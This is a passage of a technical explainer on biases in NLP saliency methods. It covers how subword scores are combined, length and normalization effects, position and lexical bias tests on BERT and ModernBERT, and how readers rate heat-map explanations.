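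Of the three, only the sum preserves completeness. The pieces together account for 0.70 of the model's output, and the mean and the maximum lose 0.30 of it. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) use this property to score whole sentences by adding up the token scores from IG or SHAP, which scores a token by its average effect when added to different subsets of the other tokens. The same reasoning applies to the pieces of a word.

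Published work uses all three rules. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, adds the SHAP scores of a word's pieces so that the scores stay additive. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages them, on the grounds that this makes a word's importance independent of tokenization, and leaves out punctuation marks because their scores would affect the average. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, takes the maximum when comparing scores with words that people highlighted, and also claims that the evaluation does not depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

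How splitting a word into pieces affects its score depends on what the piece scores measure. If "tomfoolery" contributes a total of 0.40 and the pieces share it equally, the sum is 0.40 however many pieces there are, while the mean and the maximum fall from 0.40 for one piece to 0.20 for two and 0.10 for four. If the score is instead a gradient norm and the model is equally sensitive to every piece, with a norm of 0.40 each, the mean and the maximum stay at 0.40, while the sum rises to 1.60 for four pieces. So the sum suits IG and SHAP, which divide up a total, and the mean or the maximum suits gradient norms better. Mihaila applies the maximum to every method in the comparison, including IG and SHAP.

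A word's score also depends on whether the scores of its pieces are signed. If a word has two pieces with signed scores of 0.4 and −0.3, the sum is 0.1, because one piece counts for the class and the other against it. Norms are never negative, so norms of 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 0.7. The maximum of the signed scores is 0.4, which ignores the negative piece.

Random error can also produce a length effect. Suppose the score of each piece is independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. For a word of four pieces, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.20, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the maximum averages about 0.10. Words with many pieces therefore land at both ends of the ranking too often under the sum, shift towards the top under the maximum, and stay in the middle under the mean.

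Small details of the first step can reverse the result of the second. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares the L2 norm, the sum and the product with the embedding, but its formula for the L2 norm adds up the squared components without taking the square root. Leaving out the root doesn't change the ranking in a text where no words are split. But if the 0.30 and the 0.10s in the example were norms, their squares would be 0.09 for "great" and 0.01 for each piece of "tomfoolery". The pieces of "tomfoolery" would then add up to only 0.04, and "great" would rank first.

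The rule for combining token scores sometimes matters little. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum. But this comparison would not reveal a length effect if the examples were of similar length. There is also a reason to prefer the maximum when scoring words. *DePass* (2025), which introduces another attribution method, observes that a high score on one piece of a word can mark what triggered the model's memory of the full word. In "Catalonia", which the tokenizer splits into "Catal" and "onia", the first piece could be the main trigger, and an average would dilute its score.

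Developers can avoid choosing how to combine subword scores by scoring each word as a unit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) removes whole words and repeats the analysis with subword pieces, partly because tokenizers often split medical terms and blood pressure readings such as "68/40". Zafar and colleagues point out that larger units also reduce the number of subsets in SHAP, so the same amount of computation gives a more accurate estimate.

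Masking a whole word can give a different score from summing the scores of its pieces. If a classifier can recognize "tomfoolery" from any three of its four pieces, masking one piece doesn't change the output. Sequential IG, which scores each token by the effect of masking it, then gives each piece a score of zero. These scores sum to zero, even though masking the whole word could lower the output by 0.40.

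### Long words at the top of a list

The rule for combining the scores of a word's pieces also affects lists of the words a classifier relies on most. Ghosh ranked words for two classifiers that detect slanted news, and the top ten for one included "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "antisemitic". Summing the scores favours such words if the tokenizer splits them. But they are also loaded words that a detector of slanted news should use, so the list can't distinguish a length bias from a good classifier. Masking each whole word and recording the change in output would be more informative.

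Such lists also depend on how often a word occurs in the texts. Ghosh averaged each word's absolute score over its occurrences in 212 sentences. Random errors partly average out for common words but not for words that occur once, so rare words reach the top more easily by chance. Summing the scores instead favors common words. In *TopEx*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023) give the example of "tasty", which scores 0.73 in one place and 1.29 in another. The average is 1.01 and the sum is 2.02, but the sum would grow with every further mention. They divide by the number of occurrences to remove this effect.

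### More tokens sharing one total

Sentence length enters through completeness. Because the sum of the scores is fixed, the average over $n$ tokens is

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{n}$$

With a difference of 2.0, the average score is 0.40 in a sentence of 5 tokens and 0.08 in a sentence of 25, because the same difference is divided among more tokens. This happens even when every score is correct, so it is not a bias in the score as defined here.

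The formula also does not determine any particular word's score, since one adjective could account for the whole 2.0 in both sentences. *Normalized AOPC* (2024), which examines erasure tests, hypothesizes that models typically rely on a small part of a long input. If so, the few words that matter may keep their high scores in long texts, and the average falls because many others score close to zero.

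The total does not have to stay at 2.0. In the toy classifier, every additional favourable word raises the logit, so the total can grow with the sentence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the classifier gives the baseline a probability of 0.5, the total for any text is at most 0.5, and the average is at most 0.10 over 5 tokens and 0.02 over 25. Scores that explain a probability, as in Ghosh's study, are therefore more prone to this effect than scores that explain a logit.

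A fixed cut-off favours tokens in short sentences. Software that highlights every token scoring above 0.10 would highlight an average token in the short sentence but not in the long one. *AdapLeR* (2022), which speeds up BERT by dropping unimportant tokens at each layer, instead sets its threshold at a constant divided by the number of tokens. With a constant of 1, a token must score above 0.20 in a 5-token text and above 0.04 in a 25-token text.

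### Dividing by the largest score or by the total

Normalization does not change comparisons within a sentence, because every score in the sentence is divided by the same number. It can change comparisons between sentences. For example, "charming" may have a raw score of 0.80 in two reviews but a different normalized score in each, because the longer review also contains "masterpiece", with a raw score of 1.60.

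| | Short review, 5 tokens | Long review, 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of "charming" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Largest score in the review | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Total of all scores | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| "Charming" divided by the largest score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Charming" divided by the total | 0.80 | 0.20 |

"Charming" raised the output equally in both reviews, but a heat map would show it at full colour in one and at half or a quarter of that in the other. Normalization can also exaggerate weak effects. If the highest score in a text is only 0.05, dividing every score by it still gives that word full colour.

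The largest score in a sentence tends to rise with sentence length, even when the scores are random. If the scores were normally distributed noise, the largest of 5 would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 25 about 2.0. A word one standard deviation above the average would then get roughly 0.86 of the full colour in a 5-word sentence and 0.51 in a 25-word one.

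Dividing by the total creates a different problem when scores have opposite signs, because they partly cancel. Two words with scores of 1.0 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so division turns them into 10 and −9. Dividing by the total of the absolute values gives 0.53 and −0.47, which still shows that the evidence was almost balanced, but scores a hundred times smaller would give the same result. Havaldar and colleagues use absolute values to compare two models, which makes the relative importance of topics comparable but removes any difference in the overall size of the scores.

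In their discretized version of IG, Sinha Roy and Kundu divide each score by the norm of the scores. If all tokens scored the same, each would get 0.45 in a 5-token text and 0.20 in a 25-token text. Dividing by the total instead would give 0.20 and 0.04, which is a proportionally larger decline. They also state that the method satisfies completeness, but that can hold only before the division.

### The output on the baseline

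The total can change with sentence length, because the baseline has to be as long as the text. For a text of 25 tokens, the mask baseline is a row of 25 mask tokens, and a model's output may differ from its output for a single mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu report the output for mask and padding baselines of five lengths. The last two columns below show how much would be left to divide among the words if the model's output on the actual text were 3.0 in the same unit.

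| Length | Output on mask | Output on padding | Total with mask | Total with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 2.52 | 2.03 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.95 | 2.20 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 2.93 | 1.88 |

With the mask baseline, the total score rises by almost 80 per cent from the shortest text to the longest, and most of the rise occurs within the first 25 tokens. With the padding baseline, the total varies less and has no steady trend. For a text of 100 tokens with the same output, the total is about 56 per cent higher with the mask than with padding. Dividing the total by the number of tokens still has a much larger effect on the average score, which falls from 1.64 for one token to 0.03 for a hundred with the mask baseline.

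Sinha Roy and Kundu give no unit for these outputs and do not name the model or dataset behind them. The outputs are probably logits, since 1.36 is too large to be a probability. For a classifier with a single logit, an output of 0.07 means a probability of 52 per cent, which is nearly neutral, and 1.36 means 80 per cent. Many sentiment classifiers instead have one logit per class, and the probability depends on the difference between the two, so a value near zero for one class would not show that the baseline is neutral. The figures are a reason to suspect that scores from texts of different lengths may be measured against different baseline outputs. Developers can check this by running their own model on baselines of several lengths.

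### Models treat split words differently

Scores that depend on the number of pieces in a word are biased only if the model itself treats split and whole words alike, and there is growing evidence that it often does not. Garí Soler and colleagues tested how well the vectors inside BERT and similar models capture similarity of meaning. Results were often worse for split words than for whole words, though there were exceptions, notably nouns with several meanings, where split words did better. Similarity scores were also generally higher between two split words than between two whole words. Because split words are rarer, the researchers built a second version of their dataset with words from a narrow band of frequencies.

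Controlling for frequency in this way is still not an experiment, because nobody can observe one trained model with a word both in and out of its vocabulary. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by comparing strings that just made it into the vocabulary with strings that just missed it. Common tokenizers add strings to their vocabulary one at a time, in order of a criterion such as frequency, and stop at an arbitrary size, for example 32,000. Strings just before and just after this cut-off are very similar, but the model receives the first group as single tokens and the second as two pieces. A jump in the model's behaviour at the cut-off therefore estimates the effect of splitting.

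In language models with fewer than 100 million parameters, being a single token made a string up to 17 times more probable. With WordPiece, the type of tokenizer BERT uses, the factor was about 12. In models with 850 million parameters it was still about 2.7, and the effect grew during training. These models predict text, so the numbers do not carry over to classifiers or show whether a classifier would give a split word more or less weight. But the same cut-off between single-token and split words could be used to check saliency scores. If the summed scores jumped at the cut-off but the effect of masking the whole word did not, the jump would come from the saliency method. If both jumped by the same amount, the scores would reflect a real difference in the model.

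Evidence on classification itself is weaker. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the texts that four language models got wrong, across seven tasks, contained more badly split words. The number of split words was significantly higher for the wrong answers in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, where chance would produce one or two. A second measure, which counts a split as worse if the pieces were unexpected for the model in that context, was significant in 17. Only one task, sorting questions by type, involved classifying single texts. On that task, the plain count was not significant for any of the four models, while the contextual measure was significant for three.

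Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and describe splitting as a weak cause among many. Texts with rare words may simply be harder. They give one example that holds almost everything else constant. Given the premise that ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind, Phi-3.5-mini wrongly predicted that "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand" does not follow. The model answered correctly when "bury", which the tokenizer splits into "b" and "ury", was replaced with "hide", a single token. The two verbs differ in more than their tokens, so the example is weak evidence by itself. But if a classifier fails to use "bury" because it receives two fragments, a low score for the word is accurate, and raising it to correct for the split would introduce an error.

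## Measuring preferences for certain positions and tokens in the scores

In a study published in December 2025, Kamp and colleagues looked for biases in the score by training classifiers on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the tokens nor their order carried information about the label. An unbiased method should then give its top score about equally often to each position and to each type of token.

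The study uses three artificial datasets, named after the tokens in them: noun-det-period ("det" stands for determiners such as "the"), period-comma and unique-punctuation. The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on each dataset with ten random seeds per model. The classifiers had F1 scores (a common measure of accuracy) of about .50, no better than guessing.

Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods with their default settings. The first two are the plain gradient and gradient times input. LIME deletes words from many copies of a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and Partition SHAP is a faster form of SHAP that treats groups of tokens together. The last two are versions of IG. The one listed with a multiplication by the input is probably IG as defined earlier, and the one listed without it is probably the average gradient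 alone.

### Three measures built on one distance

For each trained model, one counts how often the highest score in a sequence falls on each position and divides by the number of sequences. The result is a distribution $P$ over positions. Counting token types instead of positions gives the distribution for lexical bias. The Jensen-Shannon distance expresses how far apart two such distributions are. It compares each of them with their midpoint, $M = (P + Q)/2$:

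$$d(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Natural logarithms would make every distance about 17 per cent smaller.

If every sequence has four tokens and a method gives its top score to the third token half the time and to the fourth the other half, its distribution is $P = (0, 0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The even distribution is $U = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, and the midpoint of the two is $M = (\tfrac18, \tfrac18, \tfrac38, \tfrac38)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $M$ is $\log_2 \tfrac43 = 0.415$, and that of $U$ from $M$ is $\tfrac12 \log_2 2 + \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac23 = 0.208$. Their average is 0.311, and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.56.

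The three measures apply this distance to different pairs of distributions. Let $P_{a,s}$ be the distribution for method $a$ and seed $s$, with the model type and dataset fixed, and let $\bar P_a$ be its average over the ten seeds. The measures can then be written as

$$\text{Bias-cons}(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{s < t}\, d(P_{a,s}, P_{a,t})$$

$$\text{Bias-agg}(a) = d(\bar P_a, U)$$

$$\text{Bias-attr}(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{b \neq a}\, d(\bar P_a, \bar P_b)$$

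Bias-cons measures how much a method's preference changes between seeds, so a low value means a consistent preference. Bias-agg measures the distance from an even spread, and Bias-attr measures the distance from the other five methods.

If the method in the example favours the last two tokens with each of two seeds, Bias-cons is 0 and Bias-agg is 0.56. If it favours the last two tokens with one seed and the first two with the other, Bias-cons rises to 1. But the average over the seeds is then even, so Bias-agg drops to 0, although the explanation for each single model is heavily skewed. Bias-attr can also miss a preference, since it is 0 for every method if all of them share the same one.

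### Results on random labels

The position Bias-agg values were as follows.

| Method | noun-det-period, BERT | noun-det-period, ModernBERT | period-comma, BERT | period-comma, ModernBERT | unique-punctuation, BERT | unique-punctuation, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .19 | .22 | .26 | .26 | .23 | .10 |
| LIME | .15 | .12 | .23 | .07 | .24 | .03 |
| Plain gradient | .39 | .24 | .53 | .66 | .44 | .05 |
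| Gradient times input | .18 | .11 | .37 | .36 | .30 | .05 |
| IG, without "× input" | .15 | .07 | .11 | .16 | .23 | .04 |
| IG, with "× input" | .17 | .11 | .31 | .34 | .31 | .09 |

For comparison, with 20 positions, a method that never used one position and used the rest evenly would have a distance of .16. The distance would be .37 if it never used five positions and .56 if it used only one half of the sequence, as in the four-token example. The plain gradient on BERT (.39, .53 and .44) is therefore badly skewed, while IG without the extra multiplication (.15, .11 and .23) is about as uneven as a method that never uses one or two positions. The multiplication makes IG noticeably worse on the two punctuation datasets.

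ModernBERT had lower position bias in 13 of the 18 comparisons, while BERT had lower lexical bias in 15 of 18. Average lexical bias over the six methods was .05, .04 and .19 for BERT and .15, .06 and .29 for ModernBERT, in the order of the datasets in the table. The plain gradient again had the highest single lexical bias, .56 on ModernBERT with unique-punctuation, where its position bias was only .05.

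Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two biases, but two models that also differ in many other ways are weak evidence for that. The period-comma dataset also fits this claim poorly, since both models have the same average position bias there (.31) and almost the same lexical bias. Lexical and position values also aren't directly comparable. If a dataset has only two types of token, even a method that always picks the comma has a lexical bias of at most .56, whereas a method that always picks the same one of 20 positions has a position bias of .92.

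Small values also need care because, with a finite number of sequences, even random picks rarely spread perfectly evenly over the positions. With 1,000 independent picks and 20 positions, the expected distance from an even spread is about .06, so values of .03 to .05 may be just noise.

The researchers therefore ran a randomization test, which compares the observed values with those in a null case with only chance variation. The observed values were much larger. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the seeds share a reproducible pattern even though they partly disagree, and that random noise alone can't explain the differences between them. Position bias varied somewhat less between seeds for ModernBERT (a Bias-cons of .21 on average, against .26), and lexical bias somewhat less for BERT (.19 against .23). A method's average preference is therefore only a rough guide to its preference on a single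 classifier.

### Whether the preference belongs to the method

A model trained on random labels may still depend on position, even though no position is informative about the label. It may react more strongly to the last tokens than to the first because of its design, its starting weights or accidents in the training data. In that case, a method that gives its top score to a late token is correct. Bias-agg therefore reflects both the model's real dependence on position and the method's error in measuring it.

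The table contains evidence of such mixing. On unique-punctuation, the values range from .23 to .44 for BERT and from .03 to .10 for ModernBERT. Both columns use the same six methods, so the methods alone can't explain the difference. LIME and Partition SHAP, which change the input and observe the output, also gave uneven scores on BERT (.24 and .23). The most likely explanation is that BERT's output did depend more on some positions than on others, although a method could also have an error that appears only with one kind of network.

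Kamp and colleagues reply by comparing six methods that explain the same trained models. If one method has a preference that the others lack, the model alone can't be the source. For position bias, the method that differed most from the rest was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and dataset. That method was the plain gradient in five of the six. For lexical bias, the method that differed most was also the furthest from an even spread in four of the six combinations. The researchers expect the bias to come from the method, because the design controls for tokens and positions.

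The comparison rules out a strong position preference in the model that five methods captured and one missed. In that case, the method that missed it would have the highest Bias-attr and the lowest Bias-agg, but the results show the opposite pattern. However, the two measures agree partly because of how they are defined. If five methods were perfectly even and the sixth had a distance of .56, the sixth would have a Bias-attr of .56 and the others .11 each, whether or not the sixth was correct.

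It could also be correct, because a model can be sensitive at a position that contributes little to the output, and the plain gradient measures only sensitivity. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) adopts the L2 norm of the gradient as its scoring method for BERT because of the results of tests with planted cues. The mean did far worse than the norm in those tests, so part of the conflict may come from how the software reduces the gradient to one number. The plain gradient, in the version tested, probably adds a position preference of its own, but Bias-agg can't be used to determine the size of that preference.

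### Three sentences in every order

The second experiment used real text and a task the models could learn, namely detecting whether a passage describes a cause-and-effect relation. The sentences came from texts on subjects such as climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion. Each input consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The dataset contained all six orders of every triple, for a total of 5,400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. Both models reached F1 scores above .98.

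Here the researchers recorded which *sentence* contained the top-scoring token. One sentence in a triple will usually give the strongest signal, and across the six orders it appears twice in each place: first, middle and last. If the scores depended only on content, the top token would fall in each place a third of the time. The design also removes the effect of sentence length, because longer sentences, which have more tokens that could score highest, appear equally often in every place.

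BERT's top scores fell more often in the last sentence. This preference was stronger for non-causal inputs, where no phrase marks the class and the methods picked more function words and punctuation. ModernBERT's top scores were spread almost evenly across positions on non-causal inputs (Bias-agg .01 to .03). On causal inputs, its Bias-agg depended heavily on the method, from .01 for LIME to .11 for Partition SHAP. A distance of .11 would result, for example, if the three positions received 23, 33 and 44 per cent of the top scores, so even this bias is moderate. The preferences were fairly consistent across seeds (Bias-cons .03 to .15).

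The methods ranked differently on causal inputs than they had with random labels. IG without the extra multiplication was the most biased method for BERT, and Partition SHAP was the most biased for ModernBERT. A developer who chose IG for its low position bias on nonsense sequences would have picked the most biased method for BERT.

BERT's higher scores towards the end may also accurately reflect how the model classifies. Any one of the three sentences is enough to determine the label, so a classifier that mostly relies on the last one loses no accuracy. A more direct check would be to replace the last sentence with one of the opposite class and see whether this changes the prediction more often than replacing the first sentence does. If it did, the high scores at the end would be accurate, and a correction that spread them evenly would hide a weakness of the classifier.

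### Why erasure tests missed the most biased method

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the erasure measures introduced earlier, would have raised the alarm. With $f$ as the probability of the predicted class and $r$ as the top-scoring part of the text, their formulas are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

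The study's discussion at one point describes comprehensiveness as the effect of the context around the top token. Based on the formulas, that description fits sufficiency better.

On unique-punctuation, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were within .07 of zero for all six methods, and both were .00 for the plain gradient on both models. Neither measure showed that the plain gradient had the strongest bias. This is because, if a model gives every sequence a probability close to .50, deleting the top token leaves the probability at about .50, and so does deleting everything else. Comprehensiveness near zero then looks like a bad result and sufficiency near zero like a perfect one, but neither depends on which token the method chose.

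The failure is therefore weaker evidence against erasure tests than it may seem, because these models had no important tokens for a method to miss, and the test results correctly reflected that. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two measures to check the model instead, since values near zero confirm that it found no accidental cue in the data. They leave open whether the tests can catch a biased method on a model that has only partly learned its task.

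The near-zero values are also relevant to the earlier objection. If BERT had relied heavily on the positions that the plain gradient picked, deleting the token there should have changed the output, but on average it did not. BERT may still have a slight real preference for those positions, because all three bias measures consider only which token has the top score and ignore the size of that score. A token that shifts the probability by a thousandth counts as much as one that reverses the decision, so on random labels the measures mostly reflect how methods rank tokens that barely affect the output.

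### Correlations with word length and frequency

Lexical bias in this study means a preference for particular tokens. A full stop and a comma are both one character long and very common, so a preference for one over the other is not evidence of a length or frequency bias. A preference for nouns over determiners could reflect either property, or neither. Measuring the effects of length and frequency requires regressing raw scores for ordinary text on both properties at once.

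The nearest thing to such evidence comes from research comparing saliency scores with eye movements. Readers look longer at long and rare words, so these researchers had a reason to examine both length and frequency. In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) used pre-trained BERT, a language model rather than a classifier. They masked each token of a sentence in turn and took the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct token's logit with respect to every token. They divided these norms by the largest and summed each token's scores over all the maskings. They then computed rank correlations on two English eye-tracking datasets: GECO, in which 14 people read a whole Agatha Christie novel, and ZuCo, in which 30 people read sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia.

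| | Length, within sentences | Length, all tokens | Frequency, within sentences | Frequency, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO, reading time | .69 | .31 | −.36 | −.25 |
| GECO, BERT saliency | .65 | .27 | −.48 | −.28 |
| ZuCo, reading time | .75 | .47 | −.52 | −.36 |
| ZuCo, BERT saliency | .72 | .36 | −.65 | −.40 |

The correlation between saliency and length is striking, because long words take people more time to read, but BERT receives each token only as a number in its vocabulary. Hollenstein and Beinborn point out that language models do not directly encode word length. The correlation must therefore come from something related to length, such as frequency, word class or the number of subword pieces. Word class is a good candidate, as content words got clearly higher scores than function words.

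Separate correlations of saliency with length and with frequency can't show which property matters, because the answer depends on how strongly length and frequency are correlated with each other. In GECO, the within-sentence correlations with saliency are .65 for length and −.48 for frequency. If length and frequency had a correlation of −.7, the correlation between saliency and frequency with length held constant would be only −.05. If it were −.4, the result would be −.32. The published figures are therefore compatible with almost no separate effect of frequency and with a substantial one. With frequency held constant, length keeps a correlation of .50 to .57 with saliency under either assumption, though here too length may stand in for word class or the number of pieces.

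Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, repeated the analysis in English, Dutch, German and Russian, adding up the scores of each word's pieces. For German, saliency had a correlation of .82 with length and −.85 with frequency in a German BERT model, and of .85 and −.87 in multilingual BERT. For Russian, the correlation with length was lower in the multilingual model (.67) than in the Russian one (.72). A multilingual vocabulary usually splits the words of any one language into more pieces, so if adding up the pieces were the main cause of the length correlation, we would expect a higher correlation in the multilingual model for both languages. The comparison therefore gives little support to that explanation, though the German and Russian samples were small, at 89 and 143 sentences.

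Morger and colleagues fitted regressions with length and frequency together, but they were predicting how long people look at a word, not its saliency score. Length alone explained between 12 and 49 per cent of the variance in reading time, and adding frequency raised this by at most 4 percentage points. Because the regressions predicted reading time, they don't show what produces the saliency scores.

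Word class appears to account for some of the association between saliency and frequency. For each part of speech, *Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022) compares the words in the top 30 per cent of saliency values to all words of that class. In many cases, the high-saliency words had a lower mean frequency in the training data, but the median frequency showed no obvious difference, and the results varied with the dataset and the model. The paper concludes that the relationship is uncertain.

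The most relevant study for classifiers is *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, by Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned seven models on the tasks that the ZuCo readers had performed, which were rating films from reviews and identifying relations in Wikipedia sentences. They measured each word's saliency by taking the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its components) for each subword piece and adding these up. On reviews, BERT's saliency correlated with reading time at .61 after fine-tuning and .55 before it.

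With random weights, BERT still had a correlation of .24 on the reviews. The untrained network can't have learned which words matter in a review, so some of the agreement with readers must come from the text, the tokenizer or the way the scores are computed. Summing gradient norms over pieces is a likely cause, because it favours long words, which readers also look at more. It can't be the only cause, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 split words in essentially the same way, yet with random weights their correlations on reviews were .04 and .20. BERT's correlation also fell to .08 on the Wikipedia sentences. Wu and colleagues did not hold length and frequency constant in this comparison, so their figures show that an untrained network can produce such a pattern, but not which word property causes it.

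An experiment by de Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking*, suggests a way to remove the effects of word length and frequency through experimental design. To find out which words make a text seem polite or rude, they told 20 participants which style to expect in each block of ten texts, then slipped in two texts of a different style. Other participants read the same texts where they were expected. Subtracting one set of reading times from the other leaves the effect of surprise and cancels most of the effect of word length and frequency, because the words are identical. de Langis and Kang compared the result with IG scores from a BERT style classifier, but they made the subtraction only for the eye data. One could do the same with saliency by subtracting the scores of an untrained or randomly labelled classifier from those of the real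 one on the same text. That would remove any length effect common to both models, but not one that appears only after training on real labels.

A regression could use ordinary scores without a second model. For a word $w$, let $\Delta_w$ be the change in the classifier's output when the whole word is masked. The equation would be

$$s_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta_w + \beta_2\,\text{length}_w + \beta_3 \log(\text{frequency}_w) + \beta_4\,\text{pieces}_w + \varepsilon_w$$

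If scores depended on a word's properties only through the model's use of the word, $\beta_2$, $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ would be zero. The eye-tracking studies above report correlations or regress reading time, and none of them fitted this equation.

Even with $\Delta_w$ in the equation, a coefficient for length wouldn't prove a bias, because masking is a noisy measure of how much the model uses a word. Suppose the scores are perfectly correct, the model's use of a word correlates at .6 with its length, and half of the variance in $\Delta_w$ is noise. If use, length and scores are standardized, regressing the scores on $\Delta_w$ and length would give length a coefficient of .37, although no bias exists. Interpreting such a coefficient requires knowing how reliable the masking measure is, or using a model whose workings are known. A bias in how people read the scores is much easier to identify.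 Schuff and colleagues, who fitted a GAMM (a regression with smooth curves) to readers' ratings, knew exactly which score each reader had seen.

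## How word length, frequency and position change what readers see

In the English study by Schuff and colleagues, 50 crowdworkers looked at heat maps of short review sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a supposed sentiment classifier. The colours came from random numbers, not a classifier, so any tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the readers.

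### Five experiments with heat maps

Each participant saw the same 150 sentences in a new random order. For each participant, the researchers drew a new score between 0 and 1 for every word and punctuation mark and used it as the saturation of a red box behind that word or mark. "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don." could therefore be dark red for one person and nearly white for another. The researchers discarded 58 of the 7,500 ratings, mostly because the participant had taken a minute or more to answer.

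However, random scores do not separate a word's length from its other properties. Long words are usually also rare words and content words, so estimating which property the readers responded to requires a statistical model.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 participants and 3,750 ratings. The scores were again random, but the sentences were longer, and participants believed they were looking at a fact-checking system. A third study used real IG scores, computed in 30 steps for a sentiment classifier. Its 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings, split equally among the usual heat map, a corrected heat map and a bar chart. The results below come from the 3,000 ratings of the usual heat map.

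Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran two more experiments with 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, again with a supposed fact-checking system. The first had 64 participants and random scores, and the second had 36 participants and SHAP scores from a real model. They mainly studied how a word's neighbours affect its rating, but also retested most of the earlier factors.

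### From a straight line to a GAMM

The simplest way to analyse such ratings is a linear regression on the score $s$ and the word's length $L$ in characters, where $\varepsilon$ is noise:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 L + \varepsilon$$

If readers rated words by colour alone, $\beta_2$ would be zero. If $\beta_2$ were 0.05, readers would rate a ten-letter word 0.25 higher than a five-letter word of the same colour.

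But the 7,500 ratings come from only 50 people, and some people rate everything high. A *mixed* model therefore adds a personal intercept $b_j$ and a personal slope $c_j$ for each participant $j$:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + b_j + (\beta_1 + c_j)\,s + \beta_2 L + \varepsilon$$

These additions are random effects: the model treats them as draws from a distribution around zero and estimates how widely people vary. In the English study, participants differed strongly in their general rating level and in how much they responded to colour. The model had the same two effects for sentences. The sentence intercept was practically zero, so no sentence attracted high ratings as a whole once the model accounted for the other factors.

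Ratings are also ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. An *ordinal* model predicts perceived importance, a hidden continuous quantity $\eta$, and estimates the cut points at which people switch from one rating to the next. For the English study the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. A perceived importance of 4.2 lies between the third and fourth cut points, so 4 is the most likely rating. With logistic noise, the usual choice, the chance of a rating of 5 or more is 28 per cent. If the word's length added 0.5 to its perceived importance, that chance would rise to 39 per cent and the average rating from 3.99 to 4.25.

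What remains is the straight line. The term $\beta_2 L$ can't describe an effect that first rises and then falls, so an *additive* model replaces it with a smooth curve, built as a sum of simpler curves, and does the same for the other numeric factors:

$$\eta = \beta_0 + f_1(s) + f_2(L) + f_3(n) + f_4(q) + \dots + f_{24}(L, q) + \dots + b_j + c_j s$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the sentence and $q$ is the word's frequency. Terms with two variables are interactions. For example, $f_{24}(L, q)$ lets the effect of word length differ between frequent and rare words. The full model is an ordinal GAMM with similar random effects for sentences.

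A flexible curve could fit noise in the data, so the fitting procedure penalizes bends. The *effective degrees of freedom* (edf) measure how much flexibility remains after the penalty. A value near 1 means a straight line, and higher values mean more bends. Schuff and colleagues added a second penalty that can reduce the slope of a straight line to zero, so an edf near 0 means that the penalty has effectively removed the factor from the model. In the English study, the edf was 12.1 for the score, 2.5 for word length, 0.9 for sentence length and 0.001 for word frequency.

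The GAMM estimates whether words of the same colour get different ratings depending on their other properties. This doesn't require a correct rating for any word, which nobody could supply.

### Which factors changed the ratings

The p-values for the uncorrected heat maps were as follows.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, IG | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
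|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (colour) | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 |
| Word length | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 | <.0001 |
| Sentence length | .0001 | .0003 | .23 | .43 | .98 |
| Word frequency | .11 | .28 | <.0001 | .84 | .64 |
| Word position | .79 | .0002 | .98 | .18 | .19 |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | <.0001 | .70 | .0002 | .12 | .002 |
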